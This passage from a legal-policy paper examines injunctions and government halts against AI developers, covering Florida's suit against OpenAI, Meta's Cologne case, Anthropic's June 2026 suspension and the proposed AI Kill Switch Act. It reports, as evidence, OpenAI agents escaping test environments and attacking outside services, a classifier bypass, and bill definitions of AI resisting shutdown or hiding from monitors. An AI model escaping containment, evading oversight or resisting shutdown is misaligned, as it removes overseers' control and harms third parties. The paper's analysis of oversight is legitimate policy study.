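| What OpenAI would have to stop | What the June complaint had asked for | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent | A permanent order to the same effect | Sign-up, age checks and data handling |
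| Misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy | A permanent order against misrepresenting its risks | Advertising and warnings |
| Giving ChatGPT a human-like manner, including first-person language | No separate order, but Florida called this deceptive | The way the chatbot writes |
| Prolonging conversations to keep users engaged | No separate order, but Florida called features that promote compulsive use unfair | Product design |
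| Letting minors in Florida use ChatGPT | No outright ban, but Florida objected to the lack of age checks | Access for one age group in one state |
| Developing new models without independent guardrails | No separate order, but Florida objected to inadequate safety testing | Research and training everywhere |

The last request would affect far more people than the others. Wrongly barring Florida's teenagers from ChatGPT would harm them and OpenAI, but wrongly stopping OpenAI from building models would delay the next model for customers around the world, including those in states and countries whose officials never asked for a halt.

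Halting training also has the weakest legal basis. Florida's consumer statute applies to "trade or commerce", which it defines as advertising, soliciting, providing, offering or distributing goods and services. OpenAI does none of these things when it trains a model that nobody outside the company has used. Florida could answer that it also objects to how OpenAI designs and tests its products, and that its public-nuisance claim covers any harm to public health. But a judge could more easily find that OpenAI misled parents about a chatbot their children already use than that an unfinished model is a nuisance.

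Florida's court rules require an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, so a judge would have to decide who counts as independent of OpenAI, which tests a model must pass and what makes a model new. Developers update their models often, sometimes to fix safety problems, and a loosely worded ban could stop those updates too. The order would also need an end date. Naming the tests and lifting the ban once OpenAI passed them would solve much of this, and would bring Florida's request close to the halt that the university laboratory wants.

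### Using OpenAI's own statements against it

Florida's evidence about new models is mostly incidents involving OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. According to Stan, the motion cites a breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and an attack on RubyGems, a service for sharing code. It also cites attempts to hack US government websites and an agent's access to an Australian portal for health statistics.

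The motion also cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, including models bypassing safety restrictions or escaping from test environments. Walker and Lotz (2026) note in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* that the incidents vary in severity and that most of those investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm.

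The incidents are good evidence that OpenAI does not fully control its models, and the escapes from test environments suggest that a model can be dangerous before it is released. But they don't fit the lawsuit well, because Hugging Face and the Australian government are not Florida consumers misled by an advertisement. A state that wanted to halt development because of such incidents would do better with a statute requiring developers to contain their models during testing.

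Florida has one advantage over the university laboratory. Its courts apply a test much like *Winter*'s, but they have often presumed irreparable harm when a public authority enforces a law. If the judge does so here, Florida might not have to prove that a disaster is likely, and the main question would be whether OpenAI has broken the law.

Uthmeier also relied on OpenAI's public support for slowing down AI. According to the motion, the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast", like Odysseus, whose sailors bound him so he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. In a video, Uthmeier invited Altman to join the request if he had meant what he said. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company wanted to work with Florida and other states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company".

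OpenAI can hold that position without contradicting itself. Suppose a six-month pause by every developer would cost OpenAI $1 billion in delayed sales and reduce a danger by an amount it values at $3 billion. OpenAI would favour that pause. If it paused alone, it might lose $4 billion as customers left for its rivals, and the danger would fall by only $0.5 billion because the rivals would keep working. OpenAI would then oppose the pause, even if it sincerely feared the technology. The same problem would arise in almost any lawsuit against a single developer, because a court can bind only the companies in front of it.

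Shortly before the motion, OpenAI had announced a pause in training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. While it lasted, the pause made an order easier for OpenAI to obey, but it also let the company argue that an order was unnecessary. OpenAI could resume training whenever its own staff were satisfied, whereas Florida wanted an independent check first.

Some of the motion's evidence came from OpenAI's own accounts of what its models had done. If plaintiffs regularly use such disclosures to ask for halts, developers will have a reason to disclose less. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring incident reports, or by treating a company more leniently when it reports a failure promptly and fixes it.

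### What OpenAI could recover from Florida

A private plaintiff in Florida normally has to post a bond before a judge will issue a temporary injunction. When the state or one of its agencies asks for the injunction, Rule 1.610 of the state's civil procedure rules lets the judge require a bond or dispense with one, "having due regard for the public interest". Florida courts generally limit what a wrongly restrained party can recover to the amount of the bond, much as federal courts do.

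So if the judge required no bond, OpenAI would probably recover nothing for a wrongful halt, even one that left 100,000 chips idle for three months and wasted about $430 million.

Florida's position resembles that of the English regulators who give no undertaking in damages, but Florida judges decide case by case whether to require a bond, so they could treat the six requests separately. An order against misleading advertising hardly needs a bond, since OpenAI has no legitimate interest in misleading anyone and could keep selling its product. An order against developing new models could be very expensive if it proved mistaken, and the taxpayers of a large state could cover at least part of that cost.

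A bond might also make the state more selective. Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, is elected, and asking for a halt brings him publicity whether or not a judge grants it. If the state had to set aside money for that request, he would have a reason to drop it or narrow it to particular models and tests. But the same cost could discourage an attorney general who had strong evidence of danger.

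Florida had not obtained any of these orders by mid-November 2026, when Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) still listed the motion as under deliberation.

### Meta's training on users' posts

The German case most closely matched the argument for stopping irreversible actions. In April 2025 Meta announced that from May 27 it would train its AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in the European Union. The consumer advice centre of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Cologne Higher Regional Court for an interim order to stop the training. It argued that users would permanently lose control of their data, because nobody can easily remove a person's posts from a model trained on them.

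The technical point was sound. Meta could delete a model or train a new one without the disputed posts, but that would be expensive. Meta also published the weights of its Llama models at the time, and it could not have recalled those weights.

The judges refused the order on May 23, four days before the training was due to start. After a quick review, they thought the training was probably lawful. European data-protection law lets a company process personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest that outweighs the interests of the people concerned. The judges accepted that Meta needed large amounts of data and had no equally effective alternative. Meta planned to use only public posts, and users could object or make their posts private. The judges also found no breach of the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms combine personal data. Ireland's data-protection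 regulator, which supervises Meta in Europe, had not tried to stop the training.

The court had reason to decide quickly because Meta could not undo the training. But this mattered little once the judges had concluded that Meta was probably allowed to train on the posts. The university laboratory would face the same problem in Cologne if no law restricted Friday's release.

German law lets approved consumer groups sue on behalf of the public without showing an injury of their own. The need to show such an injury would be a problem for an American plaintiff.

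But if the advice centre had won, it would have taken a large financial risk, because section 945 would have given it uncapped liability to Meta for an unjustified order. The Cologne judges' view of the law suggests that Meta would have had a good chance of winning the main case and then claiming damages.

The compensation owed would have depended on how Meta responded. If it had trained without German posts, its model might have been slightly worse in German, and the financial loss would have been hard to prove. If it had postponed the whole training run, it could have claimed for idle chips and a late product. Having to compensate Meta for a €20 million loss could ruin a nonprofit advice centre, even though a loss of that size would be minor for Meta.

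German claimants usually have a month before they must serve an order, but the advice centre could not have used that time because Meta would have started training within days. Claimants have less time to reconsider whether to accept the liability when the danger is more urgent.

### Why the music publishers lost

In October 2023, Concord, Universal and other music publishers sued Anthropic for copying song lyrics to train its chatbot, Claude. They asked for a preliminary injunction requiring Anthropic to keep Claude from reproducing their lyrics for users and barring the company from using the lyrics to train future models.

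The two sides settled the first part. Anthropic promised to keep its guardrails against reproducing lyrics, to apply them to new models and to respond if the publishers found that they were not working. Eumi K. Lee, a federal judge in California, approved the arrangement in January 2025. Anthropic gave up very little, since it already had the guardrails and could keep training.

In March 2025 Judge Lee refused the second part, partly because the order's scope was unclear. The complaint listed about 500 songs, but the publishers wanted to protect their whole catalogues, which contained hundreds of thousands of works and changed as they bought and sold rights. Anthropic would have had to work out which texts in an enormous training set belonged to the publishers, and could have broken the order by missing one.

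The publishers also failed to show irreparable harm. They argued that the training damaged their reputation and weakened their bargaining position when selling licences to other AI companies. Lee thought that any reputational damage would come from Claude's output, which the agreement already covered. She saw no proof that Anthropic had reduced the value of licences, and Anthropic could pay any lost fees after trial. She was also reluctant to shape a market for training licences before any court had settled whether training on copyrighted work was fair use.

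In that respect, the publishers' case was much weaker than the laboratory's would be, because companies buy and sell song rights and a court can use those prices to calculate damages. But the laboratory could face the publishers' problem with scope, depending on the order it sought. A developer could easily follow an order not to release one named model, but an order not to train on "dangerous biological information" would require it to search a vast collection of text for material that experts might classify differently.

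Large publishers could have posted a substantial bond, and under the federal rules they would have known the most they could lose. Their case suggests that being able to pay does little to help a plaintiff when the judge requires proof of irreparable harm. Brooks and Schwartz would have given the bond more weight, but they would still need an order clear enough for someone to estimate the cost of obeying it.

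### Restraining OpenAI over one user

The narrowest of these requests came from a woman who sued OpenAI as Jane Doe in April 2026. *Plaintiff Jane Doe’s Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), filed by her law firm, Edelson PC, alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to write dozens of fake psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and business contacts. It also alleges that he threatened her in voicemails and used the chatbot to put a death threat into code.

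According to the application, OpenAI had several warnings. Its safety system flagged the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity in August 2025, and the company closed it. OpenAI rejected his appeal, but the next day it restored the account and apologized to him. In November Doe reported him as her stalker. OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling", but she saw no further action. Police arrested him in January on four felony counts, including communicating a bomb threat. A court found him mentally incompetent to stand trial, and in April it ordered his release because the state had been too slow to move him from jail to a treatment facility.

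Doe's lawyers wrote to OpenAI the day the court ordered the release, and sued the next day, a Thursday. The hearing was due on the following Monday. They asked for an order that would make OpenAI

- cut off the man's access and check that he had not opened other accounts;
- tell Doe if he tried to come back;
- warn the police and any other likely victims if it had reason to think he was dangerous;
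- keep his chat logs and give Doe a copy.

OpenAI agreed on Thursday to suspend the account and take some steps against new accounts while it reviewed the matter, but not to notify anyone or hand over the logs. Doe's lawyers still wanted a court order for the suspension, because OpenAI had reversed an earlier suspension within a day of upholding it. The order would have kept the account closed until a judge decided otherwise.

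OpenAI agreed to suspend the account, which was the part of the request that was easiest to reverse. It can restore a mistakenly suspended account in minutes, but it cannot undo the disclosure of private conversations. Doe had a strong reason to want the logs, which might have shown what the man was planning. But the man was not a party to the lawsuit and might have objected. A judge could have addressed this by reading the logs first and releasing only the threats.

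Doe asked the judge to waive the bond that California law normally requires, arguing that suspending one account would cost OpenAI nothing. The company would lose at most one subscription. The user could lose more, particularly if he relied on the account for work, but a bond normally protects only the party that the order restrains.

California's test also suited her. Its judges use a sliding scale, on which a plaintiff who faces severe harm can win with a weaker legal claim, and a stronger claim can make up for less severe harm. This is closer to Judge Posner's formula than to *Winter*, so the laboratory might prefer a California state court, though a 1% chance of disaster might still not be enough.

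### Whether narrow requests do better

| Case | Who asked | What they wanted to halt | Who would have paid for a mistake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida v. OpenAI | A state | New models without independent guardrails, plus several ChatGPT practices | Probably OpenAI itself, if the judge required no bond | No ruling listed by mid-November 2026 |
| Cologne | A consumer group | Meta's training on European users' public posts | The group, without a cap | Refused: training probably lawful |
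| Concord v. Anthropic | Music publishers | Training future models on their lyrics | The publishers, up to the bond | Refused: scope unclear, no irreparable harm |
| Doe v. OpenAI | A stalking victim | One man's use of ChatGPT | OpenAI, if the judge waived the bond, but the loss would be tiny | OpenAI agreed to suspend the account before the hearing |

These results only weakly support the suggestion that requests about identified people do better than requests to stop development. Only Doe's case concerned an identified person, and OpenAI gave way voluntarily. The consumer group's request was broad, but it failed because the judges thought Meta was acting lawfully, and they might well have refused to protect a single user for the same reason.

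Two other cases against OpenAI help distinguish between the possible explanations. Cameo, a company that sells personalized celebrity videos, objected when OpenAI used the word "cameo" for a feature of its video generator, Sora. In November 2025, a *Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California immediately barred OpenAI from using the name. The following February, Judge Lee, who had refused the publishers' request, granted a preliminary injunction because Cameo would probably win its trademark claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Blocked From Using ‘Cameo’ Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit* (2026). OpenAI could keep running Sora if it renamed the feature.

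In the other case, Elon Musk, his competing company xAI and another plaintiff made a much broader request. They asked the same court to block various OpenAI business activities that they said broke antitrust and state law. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in her 2025 *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* but offered an early trial on the central claims. Bray sees arranging an early trial as one use of this stage of a case. An early trial protects a company from a rival that mainly wants delay, but it works only if the disputed activity can safely continue for a few more months.

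Cameo won without identifying anyone in danger. Its legal claim was familiar, and the order it requested was clear and cheap for OpenAI to obey. The publishers could name themselves and 500 of their songs, but they lost because their claim was new and the order they requested had no clear limits. An order's clarity and cost seem to matter more than whether it protects a particular person.

The expense matters under Judge Posner's formula, by which a plaintiff with even odds of winning should get the order if its irreparable harm without the order would be greater than the defendant's with it. If renaming a feature would cost OpenAI $1 million that it cannot recover, Cameo has to show more than $1 million of irreparable harm. Someone who wants to leave 100,000 chips idle for three months has to show more than $430 million, and may have to rely on a legal theory that no court has accepted.

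Defendants also agree to narrow requests that are easy to meet before a judge rules on them. OpenAI suspended the account, and Anthropic agreed to keep its guardrails. Counting reported rulings would therefore understate how often narrow requests succeed. But a company may agree to a narrow request mainly to make a broader one look unnecessary. After Anthropic promised to control what Claude wrote, the publishers could no longer use lyrics in Claude's output as an example of damage to their reputation.

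Narrow orders can still leave most of the danger in place. Suspending one stalker's OpenAI account does not stop the next stalker, and no order about a single account would reduce the risk from a model that anyone can download. Florida's request for independent guardrails is aimed at a larger problem, and a judge who granted only the parts about children and advertising would not address it.

The university laboratory could keep its request as manageable as the narrow ones without limiting it to one victim. It could ask a judge to forbid publication of one named model's weights until a specified set of tests was complete, with a deadline of a few weeks. The order would be clear and would cost much less than a halt to all development, but the laboratory would still need to identify a law that the release would break.

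## Government halts: the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most capable models, and the company withdrew both from everyone. No judge reviewed the order first, and the government posted no bond. A public halt like this is the main alternative to a private stop right. Under a public halt, an outsider with evidence of danger gives it to officials, who decide whether to act and seldom pay if they are wrong.

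### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. A few cyber-defenders received the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic added classifiers to Fable 5. These are smaller AI systems that spot dangerous requests and divert them to a weaker model.

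Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and also sells its own models, found a way around these safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive that applied to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut everyone out. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as an escalation in the American use of export controls.

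Anthropic obeyed the order but objected the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The company argued that recalling models over such findings would stop nearly all new releases by the leading developers. It still thought the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided a statute set out a fair, transparent process based on technical facts.

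Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of attempts but also interferes with harmless coding requests more often. The government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

The halt was much faster than a lawsuit. It took effect three days after the release, whereas the NAACP was still waiting for a ruling on xAI's turbines after seven months. The Amazon researchers did not need lawyers, legal standing or money for their findings to lead to a halt.

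It is harder to tell whether the halt was justified. Anthropic later found that less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. If so, the halt removed very little danger. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and Perez notes that the government disclosed no specific national-security finding to compare them with. Anyone deciding whether to compensate Anthropic would need to know what officials believed on June 12 and why.

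The halt was also much broader than the order, which was meant to exclude foreigners but cut off American customers too. If officials had expected to pay for the losses, they would have had good reason to ask Anthropic on Friday afternoon whether it could tell foreign users from American ones, or to give it a few days to block the bypass.

Anthropic did not mention compensation in either statement. Later that month, OpenAI complied under protest with a government request to delay its GPT-5.6 model. Its position was even weaker than Anthropic's because the request was based on voluntary testing agreements, so there was no order to challenge.

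### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez's study of past incidents suggests that halts are rare even when an AI system is doing harm. He classified 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. After he removed those in which AI was incidental to the harm, 1,213 remained. In 972 of them, about 80%, nobody stopped the system. The stops in the other 241 came from several sources.

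| Who or what stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| The developer or another private organization | 76 | 32% |
| A government agency or official | 58 | 24% |
| A court | 41 | 17% |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| An automatic cutoff inside the system | 32 | 13% |

Courts based 28 of their 41 orders on public law, such as constitutional or human-rights law, and the other 13 on private claims. In one of the private cases, an Italian court made the delivery company Deliveroo change an algorithm that discriminated among its riders.

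Perez also asked what had prevented a stop in the other 972 incidents. In 340, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In 506, the technology existed but nobody had the legal authority to require its use, and in 126 the technology was missing. For agentic systems, which in Perez's study include self-driving cars and robots, the technology was missing in 30 of the 35 incidents in which a stop was possible but absent. A stronger legal right to stop AI systems would therefore have done little about the ones that most worry safety researchers, unless someone had also built a way to stop them.

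Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, did the first round of classification, each working through every incident without seeing the other's answers. They agreed 80% of the time on what, if anything, had stopped the system, but only 60% of the time on whether a stop had been feasible. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, particularly since most incidents had no stop. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 perfect agreement. It was 0.46 for what had stopped the system and 0.32 for feasibility, which is not very high.

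Perez resolved disagreements using rules he had set before applying them to the full set of cases, and decided the hardest cases himself. He also rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, mostly difficult ones, and changed five.

Some of his definitions affect the results. He does not count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm was already complete, so the 972 include a shopping mall that docked its security robots days after one hit a child. He also treated deepfakes as a legal problem, although he accepts that platforms cannot reliably screen them out beforehand. Treating them as a technical problem would give a much smaller figure than 506.

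The database is also of limited use for studying compensation, because it lists harms and near misses and so would rarely include a harmless system that someone halted by mistake. Perez can use it to show that people often fail to stop harmful systems, but not how often they stop harmless ones.

### What existing AI laws allow

Perez surveyed forty instruments and found seven with binding stop requirements: the EU AI Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean framework acts, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. Only the EU act, the Vietnamese law and one of the Korean acts provide a way to stop a system while it is running. The others work indirectly, for example by suspending a service or cancelling a licence to use the system.

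The EU act grants the powers closest to the one the American government used in June. The European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine one that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities can also act against a high-risk system that complies with the act but still endangers people's health, safety or rights. The company behind such a system has broken no rule, so it has a better claim to compensation than most.

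But the act has no rule for compensating developers halted by mistake. A developer that the Commission wrongly stopped would have to sue under the EU's general law on official liability and prove a sufficiently serious breach of the law. A reasonable forecast that turned out to be wrong would not qualify. China's State Compensation Law is more specific. If officials unlawfully order a business to suspend operations, the state owes it the necessary running expenses of the suspension but not its lost profits. Perez thinks any law on stopping AI should settle who is responsible for a wrongful stop, and he finds that American law has not.

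### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill in Congress that would give the federal government explicit power to shut down AI systems. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) sets out the following steps.

1. The Secretary of Homeland Security consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determines that a "covered incident" has occurred.

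2. The Secretary orders the company to take action in proportion to the incident, which can range from suspending some accounts to shutting the system down.

3. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but must obey in the meantime.

4. The Secretary has five days to answer. Silence counts as a refusal.

5. The company can ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, if it does so within 60 days of receiving it.

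The bill covers four kinds of incident. In the first three, an AI system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down, hides its abilities or actions from a monitoring system, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. In the fourth, it behaves in an unintended way that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. The bill applies only to systems whose computing power would cost more than $100 million, and to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them.

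A company that disobeyed could owe up to $20 million a day. That is more than four times the daily cost of leaving 100,000 chips idle in the earlier illustration, so most companies would obey. An order has no expiry date, the court has no deadline to rule, and the bill offers no compensation to a company that wins.

The sponsors describe the power more broadly than they drafted it. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, presents it as a way to shut down systems that can cause catastrophic harm. But the bill lets the Secretary give an order only after an incident has happened, which is too late if a release can't be reversed. If the university laboratory showed the Secretary strong evidence on Thursday that a model would help someone make a pathogen, the Secretary would have no power under the bill to stop the model's publication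 on Friday.

The bill would not have authorized the June directive either, at least on Anthropic's account of the facts, because researchers tricking a model into finding software flaws is not a covered incident. It is less clear whether the bill would cover a July incident in which about 700 OpenAI agents broke out of an internal test and attacked Hugging Face's computers. The bill excludes incidents during red-teaming (adversarial testing) and other structured tests, but it defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left.

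### A power to block training

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wants the government to be able to act before an incident. In November 2026, he proposed five principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains the ones that concern halts. Government agencies, or testers they license, would check the most capable models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could then block a release or even an internal training run. An expert agency would set capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one would need matching safeguards to go ahead. Amodei also wants a defined administrative process, clearly in response to the June order against Anthropic's models.

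This would help the laboratory, because an official could stop Friday's release because of a test result. The benefit would depend on the threshold. A draft bill from Anthropic that leaked in October would have blocked models only if they threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. Those figures are well above the Kill Switch Act's, but they apply to harm that officials expect, not harm that has already occurred.

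A mistaken block could set a developer back against its competitors. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic voluntarily delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, called the delay very substantial, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

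None of Amodei's five principles covers compensation for such a mistake. He does want developers to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with every regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, but adds that liability is not enough on its own. Under Amodei's plan, a developer would pay for harm caused by carelessly releasing a dangerous model and also bear the loss if the government wrongly blocked a safe one.

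Congress has not adopted any of this. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that American AI legislation has largely stalled. That may change when Democrats take control of both houses in January.

### Why the American government seldom pays

If a federal agency halts a company by mistake, the company can usually ask a court to cancel the halt, but it has little chance of recovering its losses. The Administrative Procedure Act, the main statute for challenging federal agencies, does not allow damages. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for negligence, but not over decisions that involve policy judgment, even if officials abused their discretion. The Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, but judges rarely treat a temporary safety measure as a taking.

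During a salmonella outbreak in 2008, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned people not to eat certain raw tomatoes, and sales collapsed. Investigators later traced the outbreak mainly to peppers. In *DiMare Fresh v. United States* (2015), an appeals court rejected tomato growers' claim that the government had taken their crop, because the FDA had not banned tomato sales and the losses came from the decisions of shoppers and shops. In *Seaside Farm v. United States* (2016), another appeals court rejected a grower's negligence claim for about $15 million, because choosing when and how to warn the public was a policy judgment.

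The tomato ruling would have been a serious obstacle for OpenAI if it had sought compensation for delaying GPT-5.6, since the government had only requested the delay. The ruling also gives officials a reason to make requests when they could give orders, because a company that agrees to a request has a weaker claim in court.

Unlike the tomato growers, Anthropic received an order, which would make its claim stronger than theirs, but probably not strong enough. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, and Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. Companies also do business abroad knowing that the government may restrict exports. The lost American sales might support a better claim, because the directive did not cover American customers. But the government could reply, as in the tomato case, that it never told Anthropic to cut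 those customers off.

Even getting the directive cancelled might have been difficult. The government did not state the directive's legal basis, but the main export-control statute exempts decisions made under it from ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act.

### The drilling moratorium

A court victory may not help much either. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and caused an enormous oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling for six months. Hornbeck, which supplied boats to the rigs, sued, and a federal judge blocked the suspension in June, objecting that officials had assumed every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that exploded.

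The department withdrew the moratorium and issued another with the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt and awarded Hornbeck more than $500,000 in legal fees. An appeals court reversed the contempt ruling in 2013 because the judge's earlier order had covered only the original moratorium. Hornbeck lost months of business and the fee award, even though it had won its case.

Estimates of the damage vary widely. Perez cites an article that attributes about 60,000 lost jobs on the Gulf Coast to the moratorium, and notes that two drilling companies later went bankrupt. A federal report from September 2010 estimated temporary job losses at 8,000 to 12,000. Some of the decline would have happened anyway, since the spill made regulators and oil companies more cautious. A compensation scheme for AI would face the same difficulty if the government halted several developers after one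 company's accident, because customers might leave over the accident as well as the halt.

BP, the oil company that had hired the rig, agreed to put $100 million into a fund for rig workers who lost work because of the moratorium. Lawmakers could likewise require an AI developer to pay part of its competitors' losses if its accident leads to an industry-wide halt. This would give developers a stronger reason to prevent such accidents, although a small company could not pay for a halt of the whole industry.

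### Whether liability would make officials too timid

In *Seaside Farm*, Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson worried that if people could sue the FDA over its warnings, companies would sue when it warned too early or too broadly, and consumers would sue when it warned too late. At present, officials generally owe nothing for either mistake.

Making the government pay only for wrongful halts would remove that balance. In the illustration at the start, an agency that had to pay whenever it halted a model that proved harmless could expect to pay 9 for ordering the halt and nothing for allowing the release, so it would never order the halt if it cared mainly about its budget.

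A permanent fund outside American agencies' own budgets pays most court judgments against the government. This weakens the English argument about regulators' limited budgets, but it also means that liability might not make American officials much more careful. They would still dislike lawsuits, awkward questions from Congress and news coverage of the payout.

Critics of immunity fear that it makes officials too willing to order a halt, since everyone may blame an official who allows a disaster, whereas the losses from a needless halt fall mostly on a company and its customers. But officials who face no liability are not always quick to act. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, China grounded the aircraft on March 11, 2019, and European regulators followed the next day. The American regulator waited until March 13, later than any other major aviation authority, although the Tort Claims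 Act would probably have protected it from a claim by Boeing. Officials also have to consider jobs, influential companies and their own reputation for good judgment.

A few cases cannot show which tendency is stronger. But the drilling moratorium and the June directive both stopped far more activity than the evidence seemed to justify, though there was good reason to stop some of it. It would make more sense to compensate companies for the excess than for the whole halt. Officials could then act on a real danger without a large bill, but would still have a reason to keep the order narrow.

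Payment can also encourage companies to report problems. When the US Department of Agriculture destroys a flock of poultry to contain bird flu, it pays the owner the birds' market value. It does not pay for birds that die before the farm reports the disease, so a farmer who suspects an outbreak gains by reporting early. Since the end of 2024, large farms that have already had an outbreak must pass a biosecurity audit to qualify for another payment. A similar rule for AI could compensate only developers who had reported a danger promptly and passed an independent security check.

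The department does not pay for the months when the barns stand empty, though, and idle time accounts for most of the cost of an AI halt. The Chinese rule on running expenses would cover some of that cost. An American version could pay for staff and rented chips during a wrongful halt but not for the company's lost lead, which is the hardest loss to estimate and the easiest to exaggerate.

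## When the threat of damages produces too few halts or too many

A private outsider who wrongly halts an AI developer might have to pay damages, whereas American agencies almost never pay for such mistakes. The threat of damages can deter someone with good evidence from seeking a halt. It can also fail to deter a competitor who has no good evidence.

Suppose a developer plans to publish a model's weights, and there is a 2% chance that this will cause $100 billion of harm. A 60-day halt for tests and repairs would halve that chance and cost the developer $600 million. (These figures are illustrative.)

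Expected benefit of the halt: 0.02 × 0.5 × $100 billion = $1 billion

Cost of the halt: $600 million

The halt's benefit to society exceeds its cost by $400 million if the developer's loss is the only cost counted. That figure leaves out customers' losses and rivals' gains.

If the halting party must pay the developer's full loss whenever the danger turns out not to have been real, a citizen who would bear a millionth of the harm will never halt a release. She gains $1,000 on average from the halt but has a 98% chance of owing $600 million, an expected bill of $588 million. A rival company would gain $800 million from customers it attracts during the delay. Even if the rival is certain there is no danger, it can halt the release, pay the $600 million and keep $200 million.

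### Changing one rule at a time

The table changes one rule at a time and gives the average result for the citizen, who faces the 2% danger, and for the rival, who knows there is none.

| Rule | Citizen | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Full liability if the danger was not real | −$588 million | +$200 million |
| Liability only if the halt was unreasonable when made | +$1,000 | +$200 million |
| Liability capped at $1 million | −$979,000 | +$799 million |
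| Full liability, plus surrender of gains | −$588 million | −$600 million |
| Competitors barred | −$588 million | Cannot halt openly |
| Halt cut to one week | −$69 million | +$23 million |
| Public fund pays the developer | +$1,000 | +$800 million |

No single change makes the citizen willing to halt and the rival unwilling.

Judging whether the halt was reasonable when made removes the hindsight problem from the collider case, but the citizen's margin is only $1,000. It disappears if a judge has more than a one-in-600,000 chance of wrongly calling her halt unreasonable, or if she has to hire a lawyer. She would need a rule that set out in advance what evidence was enough, such as a signed report from an accredited laboratory. The rival would still profit from a halt without evidence, and it would keep the whole $800 million if it found a plausible reason for the halt.

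Capping her liability at $1 million reduces the citizen's expected bill to $980,000, which is still far more than she gains. The state could offer her a reward, R, if the danger proves real. Leaving out her own $1,000, she would halt if

0.02 × R > 0.98 × $1 million

so the reward must exceed $49 million. Since the state would pay it only 2% of the time, the average cost would be about $1 million. Without the cap, the reward would have to exceed $29 billion.

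The reward also determines how likely a danger must be before a halt is worth the risk to her. At $49 million, she halts when she thinks the chance is above 2%. In this example a halt is good for society whenever the chance is above 1.2%, and a reward of about $82 million would lower her threshold to that. But she collects the reward only if a court recognizes the danger. If the tests missed half of the real dangers and the court closed the case when the tests ended, the reward would have to exceed $99 million for her to halt at even a 2% chance.

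A damages cap that applied to everyone would let rivals halt a developer almost as cheaply as they can file a copyright takedown. Making rivals surrender their gains works better, particularly if they also owe damages. If a rival owed only the larger of its gain and the developer's loss, it would profit whenever the court overlooked part of the gain. If it owed both, the court would need to trace just over a quarter of the $800 million gain to make the halt unprofitable.

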